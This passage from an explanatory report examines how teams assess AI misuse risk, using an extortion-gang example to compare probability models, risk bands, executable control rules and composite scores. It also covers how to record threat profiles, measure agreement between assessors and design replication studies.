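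Smaller steps are easier to estimate and match narrow benchmarks more closely. However, Murray and colleagues warn that experts may picture different mechanisms for a narrow step, and that a detailed model will miss some routes that an expert would allow for in a broader estimate. Errors in the same direction also compound. If a team underestimates the probability of each of ten steps by a tenth, its final probability is 35 per cent of the correct value (0.9¹⁰).

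For the baseline, assessors use past attack rates and case studies, and a specialist reviews the result. Murray and colleagues tested this review by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario. The specialist objected to all three, but knew that some values might be false, and two of the objections were mild. For example, the team had raised the chance of getting malicious code to run from 50 to 85 per cent, and the specialist called this "probably a little high" and suggested 60. A review like this can catch a large error, but it won't settle differences of ten percentage points. In the extortion case, two such differences more than doubled the added loss.

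### What the experts estimate

The cyber study used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 competition-style hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws. Once experts have linked the benchmark scores to risks, a later team can estimate a new model's risk from its scores without asking the experts again, as long as attackers and defences haven't changed much.

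To make that link, an expert considers a hypothetical AI system that reliably solves a particular task and everything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. The expert might then estimate how often the extortion gang would write a convincing message with such a system. The expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range.

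The experts first answer alone. They then discuss their reasons, led by experienced forecasters, and answer again. They don't have to agree. This procedure, called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's.

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These nine worked on only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small firms. They had to estimate ten values at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to provide 50 sets of answers in each round. For the other scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates while playing five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the estimates for implausible values.

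Both human and simulated experts rated the ransomware scenario. Their probabilities differed by less than 6 per cent on average and never by more than 15 per cent. But the simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70 per cent lower. These gaps multiply, so if one group's estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage are each half the other's, its estimate of the loss is an eighth as large. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'. Murray and colleagues accept that the simulated results may be systematically too low, and eight of the nine scenarios have only simulated results.

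The human experts were not always consistent either. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently ignoring it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The experts disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

### Combining the estimates

A Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' answers. Each run picks an expert at random, draws one value for each factor from the distributions fitted to that expert's answers, and calculates the yearly loss. Over many runs, the spread of losses reflects both each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement among experts.

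Taking all the values from one expert at a time keeps each expert's view intact. If a program did this with the two teams' best guesses for the extortion, it would get 63 successes half the time and 45 the other half. If it mixed the teams' figures across steps, it would sometimes get 52.5 or 54, which neither team believes. The average would hardly change, but the teams would seem to disagree less than they do.

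The shape of the distribution also affects the expected value. For quantities, the method uses a distribution whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. Suppose an expert estimates that the loss from a successful extortion is most likely $100,000 but could be anything from $20,000 to $600,000. The average is $170,000. A team that used the most likely value instead would understate the expected loss by 41 per cent, even if it agreed with all the expert's estimates.

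This effect may have distorted two of the cyber study's results. In the models, current AI raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs, but lowered it for state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues give two reasons for the decreases. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might get in a skilled attacker's way, and they tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Such ranges can reverse a result. Suppose an expert thinks AI raises the most likely extortion loss from $100,000 to $110,000, but gives a range of only $80,000 to $140,000. The average is now $110,000, so the calculated loss falls by 35 per cent even though the expert believes that AI makes the crime more profitable.

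The study's risk estimates were much higher for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks than for current AI. Depending on the scenario, the increase came mainly from more attackers, a higher chance of success, or greater damage. "Current" here means October 2025, when the best systems solved roughly 55 per cent of Cybench and 12.5 per cent of BountyBench, so a team assessing a newer model would need newer scores.

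The results are weakest for social engineering, or manipulating people, which is where the extortion profile depends on them most. Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for it, so they reused the hacking benchmarks. Their phishing estimate is therefore based on a guess about how well a system that solves hacking puzzles would write persuasive emails.

The method also leaves out some connections between its factors. More gangs would probably take up extortion if it became more likely to succeed, but the models don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success. And if testers failed to draw out an AI system's full ability, its benchmark scores would be too low, and so would the risk estimates in every scenario. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

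### Bands in place of exact numbers

Engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight use probabilistic risk assessment to trace how a fault could lead to a disaster and estimate how likely that is. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) apply this method to general-purpose AI, but ask for broad probability bands instead of exact probabilities. They argue that an exact figure for an unprecedented event would be falsely precise.

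An assessor works through the system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can access and what it could affect, and builds scenarios for each. The assessor then estimates the chance of each step in a scenario, given the earlier steps. A simplified version of this estimate multiplies the chance that a capability exists, the chance that somebody misuses it and the chance that the misuse causes harm. Finally, the assessor chooses one of nine likelihood levels and one of six severity levels, and a table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9.

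The result is still a matrix, so Cox's objections apply, but bands that grow by powers of ten suit rare disasters much better than NIST's. The top likelihood level covers odds from 1 in 1 to 1 in 10, and the bottom covers anything less likely than 1 in a trillion. The seven levels in between span a factor of a hundred billion, so some must be wider than a factor of ten.

This approach covers far more kinds of harm than the cyber study, but in less detail. Wisakanto and colleagues defend this by saying they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That makes sense for a developer looking for its worst risks, but it works less well for measuring marginal risk. At least one extortion a year is practically certain with or without the model, so both cases get the top likelihood level. Yearly losses of $3 million and $6.3 million would probably get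 the same severity level too, so the ratings would not show the model's contribution.

When assessors on a team still disagree after discussing their reasons, the framework keeps the highest well-justified estimate to avoid understating the risk. This makes larger teams more likely to rate a threat too high. Suppose each assessor independently has a 10 per cent chance of rating a threat one level too high and defending it well. The chance that the team's rating is too high is then 27 per cent for a team of three and 65 per cent for a team of ten. Two teams would need the same number of assessors, as well as the same tables, for their ratings to be comparable.

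The number of scenarios has a similar effect, because the summary shows only the highest-rated scenario for each part of the system. A team that writes 30 scenarios has more chances to find a severe one than a team that writes five. At publication, the assessment spreadsheet was an early version in initial user testing.

### Rules that a program can run

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang of the University of Southampton score a project's controls instead of using probabilities. Their assessor inspects named files, such as the project's security policy or its list of software components, and gives each control a score from 0 to 3. The control on how often a user can query a model, for example, scores 0 if there is no limit, 1 for one fixed limit, 2 for separate limits for each customer, and 3 for limits that adapt to behaviour.

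A program carries out the remaining steps, starting from a fixed edition of ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that links each attack technique to measures that could prevent it. A written policy defines which controls count as evidence of each measure. Some controls are mandatory, and others are alternatives to one another. The program sets the strength of each measure to the score of its weakest mandatory control or its strongest alternative, whichever is lower.

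Suppose a policy for restricting queries requires query limits and either access control or abuse detection. If query limits score 1, access control 2 and abuse detection 0, the stronger alternative scores 2 but the mandatory control scores only 1, so the measure has a strength of 1.

The policy also divides the measures against each technique into core and optional ones. From their strengths, the program works out how feasible the technique is:

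- 3 if any core measure has a strength of 0;
- 2 if every core measure is at least 1, but one is only 1 or an optional measure is 0;
- 1 if every core measure is at least 2, but one is only 2 or an optional measure is 1;
- 0 if every core measure is 3 and every optional one is at least 2.

If the query restriction in the example were a core measure and no other core measure scored 0, the technique would have a feasibility of 2. Anyone who used the same scores and policy would get the same answer.

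Huang, Halak and Kang also verified the rules formally, using a solver that searches for allowed inputs that break a stated property. They checked that scores and results stay on the scale, that every set of scores produces a result, that the program applies the levels in the right order, and that strengthening a control never makes an attack more feasible. All 302 checks passed. This is much stronger than testing a few cases, since even the 15 controls in their experiment allow more than a billion combinations of scores. But it proves only that the program follows its rules, so a rule that links an attack to the wrong control could still pass every check.

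### What the five-project test measured

The test covered five open-source projects and 54 ATLAS techniques. It used the 15 of the framework's 62 controls that leave evidence in public code. For each project, Huang, Halak and Kang multiplied the feasibility of every technique by its impact and added up the results. They couldn't observe the impact on real users, so they set it at 2 throughout. Feasibility is at most 3, so the highest possible total is 324 (54 × 3 × 2).

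They then recalculated the index as if each project had the top score on up to eight of the controls. The index fell from 198 to 184 for KServe, software for running AI models, and from 324 to 266 for Cassava, an example project that classifies cassava leaves. For the other three projects, it fell by 9 to 15 per cent. Every project still had at least one technique at the highest feasibility, because the changes left some core measures missing.

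These falls show how the formula responds to better scores, since nobody had strengthened the controls. In a separate test, the researchers added two controls to copies of KServe and another project, vLLM. One technique in each project dropped by one level, which takes two points off the index.

People still assign the scores, and two assessors scoring the same files disagreed in 12 of 30 cases. People also write the policy, which can determine the result. When the researchers made every control mandatory, all five projects scored 324 both before and after the improvements. When they let any one control substitute for the others, KServe's score fell from 192 to 172. To get the same figures, a second team would have to adopt the first team's policy, even if it disagreed with it.

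Feasibility also differs from likelihood because the framework leaves out how many attackers there are, what they want and how often they try. Cassava got the worst possible score on all 54 techniques, partly because the assessor scores a control as 0 when there is no evidence for it. But Cassava is a demonstration that sorts pictures of leaves, so few criminals would have a reason to attack it. A popular commercial service with much better controls could be attacked far more often.

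Since ATLAS doesn't cover the extortion, the teams would have to write their own similar rules, for example to score the company's account checks and email filter from 0 to 3. Those rules would give them a reproducible rating of the safeguards, but they would still need another method to rate the marginal risk.

*CORTEX* (2025), a scoring framework that draws on more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents, combines many more considerations in one number. It starts from likelihood and impact, adjusts for regulation, technical exposure and the setting in which people use the system, and uses simulation to allow for uncertainty. A composite like this is convenient for comparing hundreds of systems, but very different threats can receive the same score, and two teams could agree on the total while disagreeing on every component. For example, if a simple composite gives half the weight to harm, 30 per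 cent to legal exposure and 20 per cent to technical exposure, a threat that scores 8, 2 and 2 out of 10 gets a total of 5. A threat that scores 4, 6 and 6 also gets 5, although its harm score is half as high.

| Kind of rule | What goes in | How the result comes out | Where judgement remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk matrix | A level for likelihood and one for impact | A lookup in a table | Choosing the levels and the limits of each band |
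| Probability bands | Broad ranges of odds and severity for each scenario | A lookup, keeping the highest estimate | Choosing scenarios and bands; the size of the team |
| Probability model | Attackers, attempts, chances of success and damage, with ranges | Multiplication and simulation | Choosing scenarios, steps and experts; the estimates themselves |
| Executable rules | Scores for controls, from named files | Fixed comparisons by a program | Scoring the controls; writing the policy; setting the impact |
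| Composite score | Likelihood, impact and several adjustments | A formula that combines them | Choosing what to include and how much it counts |

### Do numbers give false precision?

A figure like $3.3 million looks like a measurement but is built from a series of guesses. A manager who sees it in a summary may compare it with a threshold of $3 million and order new safeguards, although Team B's equally careful estimate would have been well below it. The bands that Wisakanto and colleagues use would at least show the manager how rough the estimate is.

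Murray and colleagues reply that exact figures let experts find where they disagree. This is clearly true in the extortion case, where the table of step probabilities shows that the teams agree about access and payment but disagree about targets and messages. The teams therefore know to look for better evidence on those two steps. If they had each written "high", they would not have seen this disagreement. But the reply works only if the teams publish their inputs. Someone who sees only the totals of $3.3 million and $1.5 million can't tell whether the teams disagree about the emails, the number of gangs or the size of the losses.

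Comparing the inputs also wouldn't reveal a mistake that both teams made, such as assuming the same 1,000 campaigns with and without the model.

Another reason to use numbers is that they can be proved wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that a forecast of a "significant" increase is very hard to refute, whereas a forecast of a tenfold increase would look wrong if yearly losses stayed the same. Forecasts of smaller increases are harder to check. Team A expects successful extortions to rise from 30 to 63 a year. If victims report only a tenth of them, reports would rise from about three a year to about six. Even if the model had no effect, there would be six or more reports in about 8 per cent of years by chance. If Team A were right, there would still be three or fewer in about 13 per cent of years.

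AI abilities and criminal habits also change together, so it is hard to tell what caused a rise. Murray and colleagues therefore hope to register predictions before uplift trials, where the comparison group makes the cause clearer.

False precision comes mostly from how people report a number, and the teams can avoid much of it without giving up the calculation. They could record a range for every step, use the same formula, and convert the result into a word only at the end, with cut-offs fixed beforehand. If "moderate" meant an added loss of $1 million to $10 million a year, both teams would report a moderate risk, and readers could check the underlying numbers to see how closely the teams agreed.

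## Recording a profile and testing whether a second team reproduces it

After rating the extortion threat, a team still has to decide (the sixth point) what to record and how to check whether another team would reach the same result.

### What the record has to hold

In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) asked two teams of car industry specialists to analyse software that updates a vehicle's control units through a phone app. One team documented 27 threats, but the researchers couldn't judge 15 of them because the team had described neither a realistic attack nor a weakness. One of these read, "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." The team had also agreed on some assumptions without writing them down.

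To avoid this, the record of the extortion profile should contain:

- the inputs: a frozen copy of every file the team used, the model version, the edition of each catalogue and the cut-off date for evidence;
- the rules: the rubrics, formulas and cut-offs, each with a version number;
- each assessor's own estimates from before the team discussed them;
- a reason for every value and for everything the team left out;
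- a range around each estimate;
- the events that will make the team revise the profile.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* is a good model for the first two. It ties each assessment to a fixed snapshot of the project and keeps all judgement-based choices in one versioned policy. A reader can trace a result back to the rule that produced it, then to the control scores and the files behind them. If a later result differs, the reader can see whether the project or the rules changed.

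The individual estimates show how closely a team's members agreed. Suppose three assessors privately put the chance of writing a convincing message at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, then settle on 0.5. A second team records 0.6. Someone who saw only the final figures would conclude that the teams disagree, although those figures differ by 0.1 and the first team's own estimates differed by as much as 0.4.

Reasons for exclusions matter because without them a reader can't tell whether a team considered a missing threat and rejected it, or never thought of it. For example, the first car-industry team wrote only "Repudiation is not a problem" at a point where the second team found a threat.

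For severity, a team can express the range as a probability for each level. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, asked for these probabilities over a five-year period. They can distinguish an expert who is sure of moderate harm from one who expects either almost no harm or a catastrophe.

The team should also give numbers for the events that trigger a revision. Team A's estimates imply about six reported extortions a year. If it promised to revise the profile after a year with 12 or more reports, and its estimate was right, the chance of a needless revision would be only 2 per cent a year. But if the true rate was double the estimate, reports would reach the trigger in only 54 per cent of years. Lowering the trigger to ten reports would raise that to 76 per cent, but would also raise the yearly chance of a needless revision to about 8 per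 cent. The team should keep the old profile when it writes a new one, so that others can see where the old one was wrong.

### Fixing the rules before the results

Before they see any results, medical researchers often write a pre-analysis plan, which states what a trial will measure and how they will analyse it. Without one, they could measure 20 unrelated outcomes and report whichever looked best. Even if the treatment did nothing, there would be a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one outcome passed the usual 5 per cent significance test.

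Zhang recommends specifying attackers in advance for the same reason. Suppose a company will withhold a model if an attacker has at least a 50 per cent chance of success. If the model succeeds in 3 per cent of attempts, an attacker's chance is just under 50 per cent with 22 attempts and just over 50 per cent with 23. A company that describes the attacker after seeing the 3 per cent result can choose the number of attempts that leads to the decision it wants.

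Some security researchers already commit to their hypotheses or study designs before they have results. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) predicted how defences would change the number of weaknesses a scanner found, and fixed these hypotheses before looking at the results. It ran every scenario ten times and the counts never varied, largely because the targets were artificial and always responded in the same way. A team testing a live model shouldn't expect such consistent results. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) went further by publishing the design of an experiment on how people check threats, along with the scenarios, the lists of threats and a sample analysis script, before the experiment took place.

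For the extortion profile, the plan would contain the system form, the description of the gang, the stopping rule, the kinds of evidence allowed, the formula, the cut-offs for each rating, and the level of agreement that counts as success. The company should deposit the plan with an outsider before testing starts, because otherwise nobody can be sure when it was written.

The analogy with medicine is limited because a trial usually sets out to answer one main question, while a threat team is supposed to look for surprises. If testers find a new way to reach the bookkeeper that isn't in the plan, they should add it and mark it as a late addition. A test that real fraudsters would find absurdly easy or hard is also still a bad test, even if the team planned it in advance and followed the plan exactly.

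### Records that are dangerous to publish

A second team needs the prompts that got past the company's filter, but a gang could use them too. The record of a biological threat could contain far more dangerous information. Each of the three main ways to deal with this problem involves a different tradeoff.

The company could redact the dangerous parts. Tuma and colleagues had to do this to protect the car company's information, so one of the better threat descriptions appears in print as "Data collection of ..., which can be used to access ...". A reader can tell that this was more specific than "The phone can be hacked", but not whether the attack would work. Redaction tends to remove the details that a second team would want to test. It also lets a company hide a weak estimate, so the company should label each gap with the kind of material removed and the reason.

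The company could instead show everything to vetted reviewers, who would publish only how closely their results matched. This is the only one of the three options that lets anyone reproduce a dangerous profile in full. But the public has to trust the reviewers, and few people have both the expertise and the clearance. Those few may have trained in the same places as the company's own staff, and could agree with them because of that shared training. The reviewers should write their own profile before opening the company's, and the company should have no say over whether they publish the level of agreement.

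The last option is to publish the method but not the content, perhaps with a complete profile of a milder threat as an example. Outsiders could then test the method on the milder threat, but good agreement there might not carry over to the secret profiles. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers about mental health and disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. If threat assessors are similar, they will agree least on the secret profiles.

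A company can combine all three. For the extortion threat, it could publish almost everything except the working prompts. For a biological threat, it could publish the method, the plan and the reviewers' agreement figures, and share the rest only with the reviewers. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Reviewers could then confirm years later that they were reading the original.

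### How to measure agreement

Suppose the two teams each rate 20 threats as high or not high:

| | Team B: high | Team B: not high |
|---|---|---|
| Team A: high | 6 | 3 |
| Team A: not high | 3 | 8 |

They agree on 14 of the 20, or 0.70. But they would agree on some threats even if they rated at random. Each team says "high" 9 times out of 20, or 0.45. The chance that both say "high" is 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025, and the chance that both say "not high" is 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.505. Cohen's kappa compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

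(0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.39

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. With only 20 threats, the estimate is very rough. A standard approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.80, so these results don't quite rule out that the teams agreed only by chance. With 100 threats in the same proportions, the interval would run from about 0.21 to 0.58.

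Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the ratings are the same. Suppose two teams rate 20 threats. Both rate 18 as "not high", and each rates a different one of the remaining two as high. They agree on 90 per cent of the threats, but chance would produce 90.5 per cent agreement, so kappa is slightly below zero. The teams may well be right about the 18 mild threats, but their ratings give no evidence that they can recognise the same serious ones. It is therefore best to report both raw agreement and kappa.

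Ordinary kappa penalizes a disagreement between "moderate" and "high" as much as one between "very low" and "very high". For ordered levels, two teams can use weighted kappa, which penalizes larger disagreements more. Krippendorff's alpha has an ordinal version that does the same for any number of raters, even if some of them skip threats. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that alpha, like kappa, can be low despite high raw agreement if the ratings are unbalanced.

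*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) is a good example of how to report ordered ratings. It gives ordinal alphas of 0.75 and 0.83 for two sets of reports that pairs of people scored independently. It also reports that the pairs chose the same score 85.4 per cent of the time and were within one point 96.2 per cent of the time, which shows that most disagreements were small.

Probabilities and yearly losses need a different measure. The teams can compare odds for probabilities, and a simple ratio is enough for losses. The difference between two probabilities can mislead, since 0.001 and 0.01 are only 0.009 apart but the second is ten times the first. Comparing odds also works near certainty, where probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 look alike but the odds are 99 to 1 and 999 to 1. Correlation is a poor choice for both probabilities and losses because it would be perfect even if Team B's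 estimates were always ten times Team A's.

Kappa doesn't work for lists of threats, because nobody can count the threats that both teams correctly left out. The teams can instead divide the number of shared threats by the number of distinct threats across both lists. The two teams that found 30 and 24 threats, with 18 in common, would score 18 out of 36, or 50 per cent.

### Evidence on finding threats

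Nobody appears to have published a study comparing complete threat profiles that several teams wrote from the same files on an AI system. The closest evidence comes from conventional software security and from studies of single steps in the profiling process.

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen tested STRIDE with 41 students in the final year of a master's degree in computer science. The students worked in ten teams, which all analysed the same digital publishing system using the same documents and threat catalogue. Each team found between 8 and 53 correct threats. On average, 81 per cent of the threats a team reported were correct, but the team found only 36 per cent of those it could have found.

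Some of this spread arose because the teams could choose which part of the system to analyse. But the three teams that chose the part for readers and advertisers found 15, 38 and 53 correct threats, so fixing the system boundary would still have left a large difference. Spending more time didn't reliably help either.

The two experts marked the students' reports independently and disagreed on fewer than 4 per cent of the 260 threats. This suggests that people can agree quite well on whether a given threat is real, even when they are bad at finding the same threats unprompted. The experts had settled beforehand which threats in the catalogue applied, which probably helped them agree.

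In the car-industry study, two teams of professionals found 12 and 13 correct threats, but only six were on both lists. By the capture-recapture formula, about 26 threats existed in total (12 × 13 / 6), so the teams would have missed several between them. They shared four of the eight high-priority threats, but only two of the other 11. The study compared only two teams. They also used different versions of STRIDE, one of which deliberately skips minor threats, so some of the disagreement reflects the methods.

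Later work doesn't fill the gap. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) measured how quickly teams found threats and how many of those were correct, but not how many they overlooked.

### Evidence on rating threats

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) studied the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which many companies use to rate software flaws. An assessor fills in eight fields, and a formula turns them into a score from 0 to 10. The formula always gives the same score for the same inputs, so any disagreement comes from how assessors fill in the fields.

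The researchers surveyed 196 people who use CVSS at work. One field records whether an attack comes over a network or happens locally, and the choice is unclear when a malicious file arrives over the internet and then runs on the victim's computer. About 70 per cent chose "network" for a flaw in Chrome, and about 40 per cent did for one in Adobe Acrobat, with the rest choosing "local". Two assessors picked at random would agree 58 per cent of the time on the first flaw and 52 per cent on the second, compared with 50 per cent if both chose by tossing a coin.

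Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again, and 68 per cent of them gave different severity ratings. Each person had rated four flaws, so if one change was enough to count, a 25 per cent chance of changing each rating would produce this figure (1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68).

Wunder and colleagues chose fields that experts already found troublesome, so typical CVSS ratings may be more consistent than their results suggest. But they also found that mistakes had more to do with the fields than with the assessors' experience. A team designing a form for threat profiles should therefore expect rewriting unclear questions to reduce mistakes more than hiring more experienced assessors would. Having assessors read the instructions would also help, since 30 per cent of the CVSS users had never read theirs.

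The most direct test involving AI had much better results. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) studied a Google protocol that lets AI shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. They listed 48 threats and rated them with a scoring system designed for AI. Eight experts then independently rated 25 of these threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings matched the researchers' severity band. Pairs of experts chose the same band 92.3 per cent of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80, with a wide interval from 0.52 to 0.98.

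This is encouraging, but it tests only the rating step. The experts received a finished list, so they couldn't disagree about which threats existed or how to divide them. The threats were also mostly attacks on a payment system, so the experts didn't have to estimate how much a chatbot helps a gang that would send threatening emails anyway. That estimate is the least reliable number in the extortion profile.

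The psychiatrists' results were far worse, although they had similar training and a calibrated rubric. Their intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement on numerical scores, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 depending on what they were rating, below the 0.40 that Jafari and colleagues cite as the usual minimum. On some items, their average scores differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. The disagreement came from different priorities rather than carelessness. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another stressed keeping the patient engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture.

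Adding more raters wouldn't remove a disagreement like that. If one assessor rates a threatening email as severe because it terrifies the bookkeeper and another rates it as mild because the firm is insured, the average of their ratings matches neither view. The procedure has to specify whether severity includes fear, or have the teams rate fear and financial loss separately.

### A replication study for the extortion case

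A useful study would show where teams disagree and how much their final profiles differ. Researchers could recruit 12 teams of three, give them all the same files on the company's model, and split the teams into two groups.

Six teams would work straight through to a finished profile, as they would in practice. The other six would stop after each step and hand in their answers. They would all then receive the same agreed answer before starting the next step, so disagreement at one step couldn't affect the answers at later steps.

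| Step | What each team hands in | Measure of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| System | The completed system form | Share of entries that match |
| Threat source | Tiers for the gang's attributes, plus budget and motive | Ordinal alpha for the tiers; ratio for the budget |
| Routes to harm | A list of techniques | Shared techniques as a share of all those listed |
| Evidence | A decision to admit or exclude each file | Alpha and raw agreement |
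| Rating | A probability with a range for each step, and a final level | Ratio of odds; ratio of losses |
| Record | Another team's rating, recalculated from its record alone | Share of teams that get the same figure |

If the second group's ratings agreed closely while the first group's were far apart, the disagreement would come from the steps before rating, and a better rating scale would do little to reduce it.

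For teams that work straight through, the researchers can find the cause of the gap between their results by swapping one estimate at a time. In the numerical example, Team A estimated the model's added loss at $3.3 million a year and Team B at $1.5 million. Team B's figure rises to $2.25 million if it adopts only Team A's estimate for choosing a target, and to $2.4 million if it adopts only the estimate for writing the message. Each step therefore accounts for roughly half of the gap, the message slightly more, so the teams know to improve the test of the emails first.

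One threat gives only one final rating per team, which is too few for alpha, so each team should also rate about 30 other threats from short descriptions. The researchers would set their standard for success in advance. For example, they could require that at least 12 of the 15 pairs of teams in each group estimate the added loss within a factor of three of each other. They should also ask some teams to repeat the work months later, since the CVSS study suggests that the same person may give different ratings the second time.

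None of this would show that the profiles were right. To test that, the researchers could add an older model whose misuse is now well documented, remove from the files everything written after its release, and compare the teams' forecasts with what happened. The team members would have to be people who didn't already know how the model had been misused.

### Language models as assessors

Twelve teams are expensive, and language models could do some of the work. In August 2026, NIST released a draft guide on using AI to analyse an organisation's progress under its Cybersecurity Framework. According to MeriTalk, the guide includes sample prompts and three examples, one of which has a model draft a profile of the organisation's current security. NIST stresses that these examples are not assessment or assurance methodologies and that qualified staff should always review the output before anyone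 bases a decision on it. NIST also lets organisations structure their prompts however they like.

That freedom would be a problem in a reproducible procedure. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) asked eight models to sort six threats to 5G networks into STRIDE's categories. One model, given worked examples and set to always choose its most likely output, scored 68.75 per cent on a combined measure of finding the right categories and avoiding wrong ones. Its score fell to 55.56 per cent when the researchers put the same request into its standard chat format. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and six threats are very few. The best current models would surely do better, but a team would still need to record the exact prompt and format.

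Differences between runs are also a problem. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) ran several models three times on the same code, and none gave fully consistent results. Gemini was the most consistent, but Claude had a 15 per cent higher detection rate.

*Agentic Security* (2026) explains why results are hard to reproduce when AI agents look for weaknesses. Two customers had complained that repeated scans of unchanged code produced different numbers of findings. An agent makes a long series of partly random choices, and two runs are identical only if every choice comes out the same. If a scan involves 200 choices and each has a 99 per cent chance of coming out the same, the chance of two identical runs is 13 per cent (0.99²⁰⁰). Lowering the temperature helps, but the number of choices matters more.

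The paper addresses this by stabilising the report instead of the run. A program merges duplicate findings, sorts them in a fixed order and looks up their severity in a table, so the model never rates anything. The same approach would suit the extortion profile, with a model proposing routes and fixed rules rating them. The team should also keep the raw output of every run, because the final list may not show that an important threat turned up only once in ten runs.

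A model giving the same answer every time is weak evidence that the answer is right. Running one model twice is like asking one assessor twice, so it tests repeatability and provides almost no evidence of reproducibility. Combining runs can also make errors more frequent. Pourhanifeh and colleagues accepted a category if a model chose it in at least five of ten runs. If a model wrongly chooses "tampering" in 80 per cent of runs, this rule will accept the mistake 99 per cent of the time.

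Using several different models is better, though they may have learned from much of the same text. They also disagree in much the same places people do. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), language models rated the risks in medical answers. Their agreement (alpha) was between 0.53 and 0.71 for categories that depended on explicit wording, such as how an answer expressed a dose. It was 0.31 for overconfident claims and 0.19 for high-alert medication, because both needed clinical judgement. Similarly, a model could probably count quite reliably the emails that contain a threat and a demand for payment, but it may not be able to tell which of them would frighten a bookkeeper.

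### Does a standard form spread mistakes?

A shared form can lead teams to agree on a false result. If the form for the extortion profile has only one box for the number of campaigns a year, every team will assume that the model doesn't change that number, and their close agreement will make the result look trustworthy even if the assumption is wrong.

A form makes mistakes visible in the boxes it includes. A reader who sees "1,000 campaigns" can challenge the number, whereas a free-form report might never state the assumption. But only an unusually alert reader would notice that a box is missing. Separate boxes for campaigns with and without the model would fix the problem here, but someone has to spot it first.

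Evidence on the OWASP list of AI threats supports both sides. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that works on software security, ranks the main risks in applications built on language models, based on the views of its community and experts. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared 17 entries with a large collection of recorded incidents. Kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.20, and its interval crossed zero. Prompt injection ranked first for the experts but twelfth in the incidents, misinformation ranked thirteenth and second, and deliberate abuse of language models, the category closest to the extortion gang, ranked seventeenth and eighth.

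The incident data is imperfect too, since people may notice a false answer more easily than a hidden instruction, and three of the 20 entries couldn't be measured from it at all. Still, a company that relied on the experts' ranking might have put the extortion gang near the bottom of its list, and so would every other company using the same ranking. The researchers could find the mismatch only because OWASP had published its ranking in a fixed form that they could compare with the incident data.

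The replication study could test the objection by adding six teams that write their profiles without the form. These teams would probably agree with one another less than the teams using the form. But if several of them noticed that the model could double the number of campaigns and no team using the form did, the form would need another box, no matter how closely the teams using it agreed.
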